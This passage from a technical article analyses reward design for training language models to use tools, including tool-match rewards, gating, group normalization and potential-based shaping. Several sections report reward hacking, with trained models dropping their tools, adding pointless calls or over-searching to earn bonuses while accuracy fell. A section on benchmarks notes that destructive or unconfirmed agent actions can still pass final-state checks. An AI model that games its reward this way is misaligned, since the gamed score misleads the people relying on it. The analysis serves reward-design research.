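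$$R = R_{\text{correct}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

Necessary calls earned no bonus, because the researchers did not want to encourage extra ones. Unnecessary calls were penalized so heavily that a right answer with two of them earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with none, and a third made the reward negative.

With the penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems with a cue fell to 0.3% or less for all three cues, and accuracy held up. For the web-index line, accuracy on GSM8K problems with the cue was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty. But the researchers report the effect of the penalty only on mathematics tests, where the model never needs to search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well on them, so one would have to check that the penalized model still searched when it needed a fact.

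This penalty would also be hard to combine with a tool-match reward for a calculator, because the two conflict whenever the teacher makes unnecessary calls. The judge is told to count trivial arithmetic and double-checking as unnecessary, and a competent model can multiply 48 by 37 unaided. If the judge counted both of the teacher's calls in the notebook problem as unnecessary, a student that made them would gain 0.3 for the match and lose 1.0 in penalties. A student that made the teacher's three calls in the t(g(16)) problem would lose 1.5 if the judge counted those as unnecessary too.

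### Rewards that teach a model to avoid its tools

A reward meant to improve tool use can also make a model stop using its tools. Choi and colleagues' student models drifted toward this when rewarded only for correctness, but in other cases the reward for tool use itself caused it.

ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images. It can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of a picture and then look at the result. In the last stage of training, the developers first used this reward:

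$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{consistent}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The tool score was meant to discourage redundant calls. It was 1 for an attempt with at most one call, and fell as the number of calls rose above one. The consistency score came from judge models. One checked whether the reasoning supported the answer, and another checked whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question.

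The model stopped using its tool entirely. An attempt with no calls got a perfect tool score, so a call could raise the reward only by improving the answer. The cropped image could also fail its check. Early in training, many crops were poor, so answering without cropping was safer.

The developers fixed this by changing the tool score to 0 for an attempt with no calls. They also halved its weight to 0.1 and used the other 0.1 as a bonus for making at least one call. With n calls, up to a maximum of eight, the new tool score is

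$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n = 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{(n-1)\,\pi}{7}\right) & \text{if } 1 \le n \le 8 \end{cases}$$

which is 1 for a single call, 0.95 for two and 0 for eight. Here is what three attempts with the right answer and sound reasoning would earn, if a useless crop fails the judge's check and an attempt without a crop skips it:

| | Original reward | Revised reward |
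|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, cropping could lower the model's reward but not raise it. The revised reward makes a useful crop the best choice, but a useless crop now earns 0.05 more than none. On a question the model can answer without cropping, it would earn slightly more by adding an unnecessary crop, much like the student that subtracts 1 from 1. This too is inferred from the formula, and the developers do not report how often it happened.

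They do report that the model no longer abandoned its tool. The whole last stage of training, which used the revised reward, raised accuracy on a test of high-resolution images from 86.4% to 91.4%. Earlier, they had also edited the fine-tuning data to prevent needless tool calls, removing image operations that added nothing and keeping only the written reasoning. When they skipped this step, the fine-tuned model called the tool on questions that didn't need it, and its score on a test of medical images fell from 58.4% to 51.4%.

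#### When later calls look worse than earlier ones

Another reward led the model to avoid tool calls, even though it judged the quality of each call. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to judge tool calls. They had DeepSeek-R1 label the searches in 10,000 trajectories, counting a search as good only if it was necessary for progress and well worded. The reward model learned to predict these labels by giving each call a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers used the scores as rewards alongside correctness.

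Later searches tended to score lower than earlier ones, because mistakes accumulate over an attempt. That became a problem when they used the usual GRPO method of comparing all the tool-call scores in a group with a single average. Suppose that a group has three attempts. Each makes a first search that scores 0.9. One attempt stops there, and the other two make a second search, scoring 0.7 and 0.5. The following table shows each score after subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation. In the middle column both are taken over all five searches, and in the last column only over searches made at the same point in an attempt:

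| | Compared with all searches | Compared with searches at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| First searches (0.9 each) | +0.75 | 0 |
| Better second search (0.7) | −0.50 | +1 |
| Worse second search (0.5) | −1.75 | −1 |

With a single average, even the better second search counts against the model, while the attempt that stopped after one search avoids any penalty. Ma and colleagues found that a model trained this way came to make fewer calls, which they describe as reward hacking. Comparing second searches only with other second searches reduced the problem, because a good one can then earn a positive score. It also raised accuracy slightly, from 41.2% to 42.5%, without new data or changes to the reward model.

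When Ma and colleagues rewarded tool calls only for being well made, the model performed worst, which they attribute to too many calls. Rewarding calls only for being necessary led the model to make fewer, possibly of lower quality. Requiring both gave the best results and kept the number of calls fairly stable.

A reward model like this would catch some decorative calls that set matching misses. It could give `subtract(1, 1)` a low score, because the call makes no progress towards the answer. But it scores each call as soon as the result arrives, before the student writes anything more, so a sensible call gets the same score whether the student then uses the result or ignores it.

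## How an honest match can still mislead

A tool-match reward can go wrong even if the student never games it. With set matching, some sound solutions miss the bonus and some poor ones get it, and the student is rewarded for copying calls that the teacher didn't need.

### Several right ways to solve one problem

The two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle are 5 and 12. How long is the third side? By Pythagoras' theorem, it is √(5² + 12²) = 13. Suppose the teacher calls `power(5, 2)`, `power(12, 2)`, `add(25, 144)` and `sqrt(169)`, so that its tool set is {power, add, sqrt}. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, with 0.7 for the right answer, 0.3 for the teacher's tools and 0.1 for valid calls, six made-up attempts would earn these rewards:

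| Attempt | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the teacher's calls | 13 | 1.1 |
| Squares each side with `multiply` | 13 | 0.8 |
| Squares each side mentally | 13 | 0.8 |
| Makes the teacher's calls, then checks with `multiply(13, 13)` | 13 | 0.8 |
| Makes the teacher's calls, then checks with `power(13, 2)` | 13 | 1.1 |
| Adds the sides before squaring | 17 | 0.4 |

The second attempt is as sound as the first, but it loses 0.3 for multiplying 5 by 5 instead of raising 5 to the power of 2. Set matching allows for differences in the order and number of calls but not in the choice of tools, so Choi and colleagues are only partly right that it lets the student follow other valid reasoning paths.

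The calculator has many overlapping functions. A student can replace `add` with `sum_numbers`, or `sqrt(169)` with `power(169, 0.5)`. If substitutes like these are counted, ten tool sets solve the triangle problem without an unnecessary call, but only one earns the bonus.

The two attempts that include a check show how arbitrary the penalty can be. Both students square 13 to confirm that they get 169, but one loses 0.3 because it used a function that the teacher hadn't.

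The last student confuses (5 + 12)² with 5² + 12² and calls `add(5, 12)`, `power(17, 2)` and `sqrt(289)`. These are exactly the teacher's three tools, so the student gets the bonus that the correct solution with `multiply` missed. The correct solution still scores higher overall because of the correctness term, but the match term alone ranks the wrong solution above it. Ordered match would reject this attempt, but it ignores arguments, so it would still accept a student that misread 12 as 15 and otherwise followed the teacher's steps.

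Alternative methods mainly make a failure to match less informative. In the earlier example, 60% of attempts were sound, and the student matched on 90% of its sound attempts and 20% of its unsound ones. Suppose half of each kind now use an equally good second method, so the match rates fall to 45% and 10%. A matching attempt is still sound 87% of the time, but a non-matching attempt is now sound 48% of the time, up from 16%. GRPO may still make a non-matching attempt less likely when other attempts at the same problem earn the bonus.

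Longer problems make this worse, because each step with interchangeable tools multiplies the number of valid solutions. *TIER* (2026) reports that rewards based on a reference trajectory collapse on longer chains of calls because they penalize valid alternatives. Its own reward uses no reference and depends only on whether the format is valid, the calls fit the tools' specifications and run, and the answer is right. All five correct attempts in the table would earn full marks, but so would a correct attempt with pointless extra calls.

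### Calls the teacher didn't need

In the t(g(16)) problem, the teacher had already worked out the answer when it sent `sqrt(16)`, `sqrt(4)` and `subtract(3, 2)` together. Its plan listed the result it expected from each call. If the calculator had returned 5 for `sqrt(16)`, the other two calls would have been the same.

Choi and colleagues present this trajectory as an example of concise tool use, in which each call corresponds to a necessary step. Each call does correspond to a step in the calculation, but the teacher had already finished it. With enough references like this, a student could learn to send finished sums to the calculator by following its teacher.

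We can't tell from one printed example how common such references are, but a designer could get a rough estimate with a simple program. When a teacher sends several calls at once, the program would check whether an argument of one call equals the result of another. In this trajectory, it would find the 4 in `sqrt(4)` and the 2 in `subtract(3, 2)`. Some matches would be coincidences, but in many cases the teacher would have worked out an intermediate result before the calculator did.

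### What a filter for correct answers leaves in

Choi and colleagues kept only the teacher's correct trajectories. This filter removes any mistake that changed the answer but leaves other flaws, such as unnecessary calls, roundabout methods and errors that happened to cancel out. They therefore treat these trajectories as references for distillation rather than as ideal solutions.

Such a filter can let through a lot of unrelated material. In a programming task described in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a model had to remove duplicates from a list while keeping the original order. One response gave a correct function and then continued into unrelated code about Android permissions, for a total of 6,945 tokens. It passed because the checking program ran only the relevant block of code. Another correct response took 114 tokens.

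The filter also favors problems that are easy for the teacher, since the teacher gets those right most often. These are probably also the problems where it least needs a calculator.

A stricter filter can keep only trajectories in which the tools' results were helpful. On tasks involving images, *OpenVisTool* (2026) compares a model trained on such trajectories with one trained on trajectories selected only for being correct. The researchers gave a separate 9-billion-parameter model each trained model's tool calls and results, without the reasoning or answers. The calls from the model trained on helpful trajectories consistently helped the separate model more.

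*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that filtering to keep only clean successes can remove examples in which an agent finds and fixes a mistake. A small student that often makes invalid calls may need those examples most.

### The best tools for a teacher and for a student

Even if the teacher chose its tools perfectly for itself, they might not suit a student with one hundredth of its parameters. In Choi and colleagues' measurements, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model made far more invalid calls than the teacher and lost far more accuracy when it did. If the invalid calls caused those losses, an extra call, such as one made only to check a result, lowered the student's accuracy by about 9 points on average and the teacher's by only about 0.01.

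The actual harm to the student is probably smaller, and it shrinks with training. But early in training, a reward for copying the teacher's checks encourages the student to take a risk that the teacher barely faced.

A strong teacher can also use fewer tools than the student needs. A 235-billion-parameter model might multiply 48 by 37 in its reasoning and call only `subtract`. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that needs a tool for the multiplication would then lose the bonus by calling one.

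*ToolVision* (2026) reports this kind of problem in models that inspect images. The researchers let a strong teacher, Qwen3.6-plus, decide when to use its visual tools, and kept 4,257 trajectories with correct answers. The teacher could usually find the relevant part of an image without help, so these trajectories contained almost no cropping guided by an object detector. A student fine-tuned on them also rarely cropped this way. For their own training data, the researchers kept an operation only after checking that it ran and added useful evidence.

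### Over-calling after distillation from two teachers

Distillation can also make a student call tools too often, even when its teachers call them at the right times. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers of the same size, one specialized in tool calls and the other in direct answers. The training program sent each example to the appropriate teacher. They used no tool-match reward. For most of training, the student wrote its own replies, and each update moved its probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's.

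To limit the amount of data, each teacher returned probabilities for only its 32 most likely tokens. On prompts that needed a direct answer, these tokens accounted for 99.99% of the answering teacher's probability, but they included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of prompts. This teacher therefore usually gave no direct correction when the student was likely to call a tool by mistake. The tool-calling teacher ranked the same token first on all 500 tool prompts that the researchers examined, so it consistently made calls more likely.

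The researchers tested the student on 4,000 decisions about whether to call a tool. Here are the results in percent:

| | Calls when a direct answer was needed | Calls when a call was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2 | 68.5 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of example | 4.9 | 75.5 |
| Distilled from two teachers | 14.2 | 91.5 |
| Distilled, with the missing token restored | 3.7 | 79.1 |
| Distilled, with the student's likeliest tokens added | 7.4 | 87.0 |

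The distilled student made unneeded calls almost three times as often as the fine-tuned one. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 28.8% for the distilled student and 10.25% for the fine-tuned one. These comparisons are only rough, because the fine-tuned models had a different training objective and schedule, and Shen and colleagues trained only one of each.

The evidence about the cause is better. Restoring the missing token to the answering teacher's list at every position in the reply cut unneeded calls to 3.7%, averaged over three training runs. Adding a different token of similar probability left the rate at about 13%. Restoring the missing token only at the start of the reply also hardly helped, because the student made its calls later. However, restoring it at every position also made the student miss many more of the calls it needed to make.

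The experiment did not reward matching tools, but it shows how an incomplete comparison with good teachers can teach a bad habit. Set matching could have a similar gap if every reference contains a tool call, because no training problem would reward the student for answering without one. A designer could fill the gap by adding problems that the teacher solved without tools. Their reference sets are empty, so the student matches only if it makes no calls.

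### Checking what the calls achieved

Designers of tool-use benchmarks have also had to decide how to handle multiple valid solutions. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard benchmark existed before theirs partly because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid. For single requests, BFCL compares the structure of the model's call with a reference. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples of correct calls that this comparison marks as wrong.

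BFCL's multi-turn tests work differently. They use simulated services, such as a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checking code and found that it runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. After each of the user's turns, it makes two comparisons:

- The visible state of the two copies must be the same, so the same files must exist and the same orders must be open.
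- Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn must appear somewhere among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

The code also contains a check on the order of the calls, but it is switched off. A model can therefore take a different route from the reference and make extra calls without penalty, provided that it ends in the same state and its tool calls return the required results. Because of the second condition, a model will fail if it calculates an average without a tool when the reference uses one.

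Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, go further. Their benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first term is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two different choices would save. The agent may look up whatever it likes, but it must make exactly the right change to the database, and its replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

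The researchers chose to compare databases because trajectories for the same task can vary widely, and the comparison is quick and objective. It is fair only if each task has a single correct outcome, so they revised the customer's instructions after trial runs to remove ambiguities, and ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo.

Checking the final state can also miss bad actions along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, even though the shop's rules require it. In BFCL, a model that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that leaves it alone. When Kovalenko and Redchych added penalties for destructive calls that the user hadn't requested, the top-scoring of 11 open models lost 14.5 points, though the ranking barely changed.

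BFCL can also penalize caution. In its basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive action, such as deleting a file or placing an order, and none asks for confirmation first. The simulated user follows a script and never replies to questions, so a model that stops to ask fails the turn. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that the benchmark once checked what models do when they lack necessary information, but only for eight days.

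Some designers therefore combine the two approaches. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains models with the reward

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{state}} - \gamma\,P_{\text{length}}$$

which adds a comparison of the calls to a comparison of the final databases and subtracts a penalty for long sequences of calls.

None of this helps much with a calculator, because a calculator has no state to change. The only outcome to check is the answer, which the correctness reward already covers.

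### Alternatives to a single reference

For a calculator, the most direct solution is to accept several tool sets. The designer has the teacher solve each problem several times, keeps the distinct tool sets D₁ to D_k from its correct solutions, and pays the student for matching any of them:

$$R_{\text{match}} = \mathbf{1}[\,D_S \in \{D_1, \dots, D_k\}\,]$$

If the teacher sometimes squared numbers with `multiply`, the second attempt at the triangle problem would now earn 1.1. But the teacher may never use some valid methods, and if it sometimes makes unneeded calls, sets that include those calls become acceptable too. The approach also takes more time. In Choi and colleagues' setup, five teacher passes would take nearly as long as a training run.

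A designer could instead reward only the tools that most successful solutions share. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) defines this set as the tools that appear in more than half of an agent's successful runs, and links departures from it to failure. This suggests that a reference set can be informative. But the paper acknowledges that the set becomes sparse when a task has several equally good solutions that use different tools. If half of the successful runs used a web search and the other half a direct database query, neither tool would be in the set.

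Another option is to have a language model judge the attempt. The judge in *CIPO* (2026) evaluates finished agents. It receives the reference calls but treats them as only one possible solution. In training, such a judge would have to run on every attempt, and the student might learn to exploit its mistakes.

#### Tools that help the student itself

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, reward a tool when it seems to help the student being trained. Their students write code to manipulate images, for example by rotating a photograph or enlarging small text. The researchers made many of the problems by rotating or flipping an ordinary image, so they knew which operation would undo the change. They call these operations must-use tools and reward them directly, without a teacher's demonstration.

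Even a list made this way can miss valid alternatives. Flipping an image both horizontally and vertically has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees, but a student that flipped the image would not have used the listed rotation tool.

For optional tools, such as increasing the contrast, the training program compares the student's own eight attempts at a problem. It splits them into those that used an optional tool and those that didn't. If the first group was more accurate and the second had at most one success, every successful attempt with the tool earns a bonus based on the difference:

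$$r_{\text{nec}} = \max(0,\; \text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it})$$

Suppose five of eight attempts increased the contrast. Four of those five succeeded, but only one of the other three did, so the difference in success rates is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. This rule avoids part of the capacity problem, because using a tool that helps only a much larger model earns no reward, and the comparison changes as the student improves.

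But eight attempts are very few. Suppose a tool makes no difference, four attempts use it and four don't, and each has a 25% chance of success. The tool would still earn a bonus on about a third of such problems. A real difference in accuracy can mislead too, because the student may use a tool more often when it has already interpreted the problem correctly. Guo and colleagues also give a further bonus to any correct attempt that uses an optional tool, which could reward a call that didn't help.

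They limit such effects with penalties for using too many turns, rotating images that were already upright, and reaching the right answer after cropping the wrong part of the image. On their own test of problems that require several tools, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with the full reward, 55.9% without the penalties, and 50.7% without the rewards for tools. These results support the reward as a whole, but they don't show how much the rule for optional tools contributed, because the researchers removed it together with the reward for must-use tools.

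### The case for a single reference

A single reference is easy to produce, and students trained with the full reward did better than those trained on correctness alone, despite the ways a match can mislead.

Their success is not so surprising, because many of the errors are harmless. If `power` and `multiply` square a number equally well, a student that learns to prefer `power` loses only variety. A consistent preference may even help a small model by giving it fewer options to learn. The errors matter more when the teacher's choice is worse for the student than the alternative, as with risky checks or a multiplication that only the teacher can do without a tool.

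Choi and colleagues did not train a student with several accepted tool sets per problem. Their results therefore support using one reference over none, but don't show how much better several would be.

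## How correctness and process rewards combine

To reward both right answers and good tool use, a designer must combine two scores into one reward. Choi and colleagues add them. A designer can also gate the process reward, so that only attempts with right answers earn it, or schedule it, so that its influence changes during training. The choice can determine whether a student earns more reward by becoming less accurate.

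### Adding and gating

Set aside Choi and colleagues' small reward for valid calls. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let m be 1 if the student's tools match the teacher's and 0 if they don't. The two rewards are then

$$R_{\text{added}} = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,m \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gated}} = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,c\,m$$

They differ only for a wrong answer with matching tools, which earns 0.3 under addition and nothing under the gate. Both rewards give any right answer more than any wrong one, so it might seem that neither could favor a less accurate student. But training raises the average reward over many attempts, and more matches can make up for fewer right answers. Suppose a student's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% while its match rate rises from 30% to 80%:

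| | Accuracy | Match rate | Added reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 0.51 | 0.474 |
| After | 40% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.376 |

The additive reward rises slightly even though the student gets a third fewer problems right, while the gated reward falls by a fifth. With these weights, the additive reward stays the same if a student loses one point of accuracy for every 2⅓ points of matching it gains.

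The gated figures assume that right and wrong answers match equally often, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. A student's average gated reward is always between 0.7 and 1.0 times its accuracy, so the reward is at least 0.42 before the change and at most 0.40 after it.

The same bounds show that a gate limits the trade but doesn't rule it out. A student with 45% accuracy whose right answers always match earns 0.45, more than the 0.42 earned by a student with 60% accuracy whose right answers never match.

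### What group normalization does to the weights

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 suggest that correctness always counts for more than twice as much as matching. Under GRPO this is often untrue, because correctness cancels out of any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Here are three groups of four attempts:

| | Added rewards | Advantages | Gated rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
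| All wrong, two match | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All right, two match | 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two right, one of each pair matches | 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | +1.31, +0.53, −0.53, −1.31 | 1, 0.7, 0, 0 | +1.31, +0.63, −0.97, −0.97 |

When every attempt is wrong, the added reward updates the model only on tool choice. This update is as strong as one from a group where half the answers are right. Lowering the match weight from 0.3 to 0.03 would not weaken it, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks by the same factor.

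When every attempt is right, a sound solution that uses other tools gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer gets under a plain correctness reward when half the group succeeds. Gating doesn't change this, because every attempt has passed the gate.

The weights therefore matter only in groups with both right and wrong answers, and such groups become rarer as a student masters its training problems. A student that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all ten attempts right on about 60% of its visits to that problem. On those visits, it can learn only from the match term. This may be one reason scores changed so little when Choi and colleagues varied the weights.

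One remedy is to subtract the group's mean but skip the division. If the rewards are added, the advantages in the first two groups would then be ±0.15. In a group with half its answers right and no differences in matching, they would be ±0.35. This would keep the intended ratio between the weights, but it has other problems.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a different remedy. Their method, whose full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each reward within the group before combining them. For correctness and matching, the advantage of attempt i is

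$$A_i = 0.7\,\frac{c_i - \mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)} + 0.3\,\frac{m_i - \mathrm{mean}(m)}{\mathrm{std}(m)}$$

A term is zero if all attempts in the group have the same value. A last step normalizes the results over the whole batch of problems, so the advantages don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

GRPO discards information that this method keeps. In each of the following groups of four, one attempt earns more than the other three, which tie. GRPO gives all three groups the same advantages:

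| | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| One is right and matches, three do neither | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| One is right without matching, three are wrong but match | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.69, −0.23 |
| All are wrong, one matches | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.52, −0.17 |

The numbers in each cell are for the best attempt and for each of the others. GDPO gives the strongest update to the group whose best attempt is better in both respects. It also softens the penalty for using other tools. When all attempts are right and half match, a sound solution that uses different tools gets −0.3 instead of −1.

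The batch step can undo some of this. It rescales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so problems keep their relative influence. But if no problem in the batch had both right and wrong answers, correctness differences wouldn't contribute to the scale, and the ±0.3 could grow back to about ±1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also say that GDPO can separate attempts that earned different parts of the reward but have the same total. It cannot do so when two yes-or-no rewards have equal weights and every attempt in a group earns exactly one of them, because each attempt's two normalized values are then exact opposites and cancel.

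#### Results on tool calling

To test GDPO on tool calling, the researchers used Qian and colleagues' training data and their two rewards, one for matching the reference calls and one for correct format. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four attempts per question, and tested them on version 3 of BFCL. The trained models' results, in percent, are averages over five runs:

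| | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, correct format | 3B, accuracy | 3B, correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.88 | 4.74 | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 points of accuracy on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. With five runs per method, this is better evidence than most comparisons of tool-use rewards. But neither reward depends on a final answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the trade-off between answering correctly and matching tools.

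Removing the division left the smaller model unable to produce the required format, probably because the format reward has a range of only 1, compared with 6 for the calls. When all four attempts make equally good calls, the division magnifies differences in format, so GRPO can learn from a reward that would otherwise be too weak. This magnification is harmful when the small reward is a poor proxy.

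#### Where separate normalization can fail

GDPO can also reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose five of ten attempts are right, and the only attempt that matches the teacher's tools is wrong. Because the match is so rare, its normalized value is +3, which adds 0.9 to the attempt's advantage. The wrong answer contributes −0.7. The total is +0.2, so training makes the attempt more likely. GRPO would give the same attempt −0.24. A gate would prevent the problem because the wrong answer would earn no match reward, and its advantage would be −0.7.

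Verma tried a similar method on a model that answers questions with a search tool, normalizing five rewards separately. None of the four versions tested beat a gated sum, but one became unstable and another ran out of memory, so those two runs are weak evidence against the method. Verma's main explanation is that the five rewards are not independent. An attempt that searches well tends to find more support for its answer but also uses more resources, so the separately normalized rewards partly cancel. Verma adds that normalizing every reward to the same scale leaves correctness with no more influence than a penalty for repeated searches. A designer can restore that influence by applying weights after normalization, as in the formula above.

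*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO for similar work, training a search agent, because the method preserves each reward's contribution.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning had a version of this problem long before language models. Designers often add "shaping" rewards for progress towards a distant goal, and the learner sometimes collects these rewards without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. It rode in circles instead, because it earned a reward for moving towards the destination and lost nothing for moving away.

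Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. A designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a language model, a state is the text so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 if they count in full. Adding F to the original reward never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make an inferior policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

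The proof of safety is easiest to follow with γ equal to 1. Over an attempt with T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished attempt has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on the starting point, so it is the same for every attempt at a problem and cannot favor one over another. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the same idea through cycles: the bonuses must add up to zero whenever the learner returns to where it was. The bicycle's bonuses did not, and a full circle earned a profit. (Summing scores for individual reasoning steps runs a similar risk, because a longer attempt has more steps to score.)

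A designer could try to make a tool-match reward safe in this way. In the notebook problem, the potential would rise by 0.15 for each of the teacher's tools that the student has called, and return to zero when the student answers. The student would earn 0.15 for calling `multiply` and another 0.15 for calling `subtract`, then lose 0.3 when it answers. Its total bonus would be zero, the same as for a student that calls no tools. Under GRPO as described here, which gives the whole attempt a single reward, the bonus would therefore have no effect. It could help only a training method that credits each call separately.

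The usual tool-match reward leaves one finished attempt 0.3 ahead of another at the same problem, so it cannot come from a potential and the guarantee doesn't apply. Take a small student that solves a certain kind of problem 90% of the time in its reasoning, but less often with the teacher's tools because it makes bad calls. Its best policy depends on the reward:

| | Using the teacher's tools earns more if it succeeds on |
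|---|---|
| Correctness only | more than 90% of attempts |
| Correctness and match, gated | more than 63% of attempts |
| Correctness and match, added | more than 47% of attempts |

For example, with a 55% success rate using tools, the student would earn more reward by using them if the bonus were added to the correctness reward, but not if the bonus were gated on correctness. At 70%, both rewards would favor the tools and make the student less accurate. Gating helps, but a gated bonus isn't potential-based either.

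This harm is greatest for a small student that can't do everything its teacher can. Choi and colleagues keep only problems that the teacher solved, so the teacher's own attempt at each one is both correct and a match. A student that could always reproduce that attempt would earn the maximum reward under addition or gating, with perfect accuracy. For such a student, the bonus only rules out other good solutions.

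### What happened without a gate

Verma's 4-billion-parameter search agent is the clearest case of an added reward rising while accuracy fell. Its first multi-part reward was a weighted sum. The agent earned points for overlap between its answer and the reference answer, and for support from the passages it had found. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls. Apart from the overlap points, the agent could gain or lose points whether or not its answer was right.

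At step 500, the agent got about 26.8% of separate test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had climbed to about 0.50 and about 88% of its answers appeared to have support, but its test accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as responses grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then gated the other terms. If f is the overlap score, from 0 to 1, and B is the sum of the other terms, the new reward is

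$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,B \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An answer with no overlap earns nothing for B. The multiplier is 0.31 when the overlap is one half and 0.73 when the answer is perfect. A smooth gate is useful because it gives partial credit, so a nearly correct answer earns something for good searching. Verma argues that a smooth gate is better than an on-off one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't help here because this kind of training treats the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it.

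Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In a later comparison, an ungated version did worse but did not collapse, while a version rewarded only for overlap searched excessively and collapsed. These are one practitioner's small runs, and the accuracy figures are shaky. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not explain the difference. That difference is larger than the fall in accuracy that revealed the hacking, though the fall may still be real if the test stayed the same during that run.

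#### Searching too little and too much

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better. The judge could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical papers before deciding. It earned 1 for picking the better answer, and only then could it earn another 0.5 for choosing the right search tool.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the judge stopped searching, wrote shorter responses and got noticeably worse. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, it searched too much in both training and testing. They suggest that it was earning the tool reward even when its verdicts were wrong. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no significant difference.

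The results fit the arithmetic above, but the researchers don't report the ungated judge's accuracy. Excessive searching takes extra time and money, but without that figure we can't tell whether it also made the verdicts worse.

#### Three test problems' worth of evidence

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, do report accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that introduce a new mathematical concept and end with a proof. During training, the model saw solutions to the easier parts of each problem as hints. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each proof was right and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. If p is that rating, the reward for a right answer was

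$$0.6 + 0.4\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{4}\right)$$

and the reward for a wrong one was 0. Tu and colleagues compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which let wrong answers earn something, and with a plain weighted sum:

| | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | "Hacking rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

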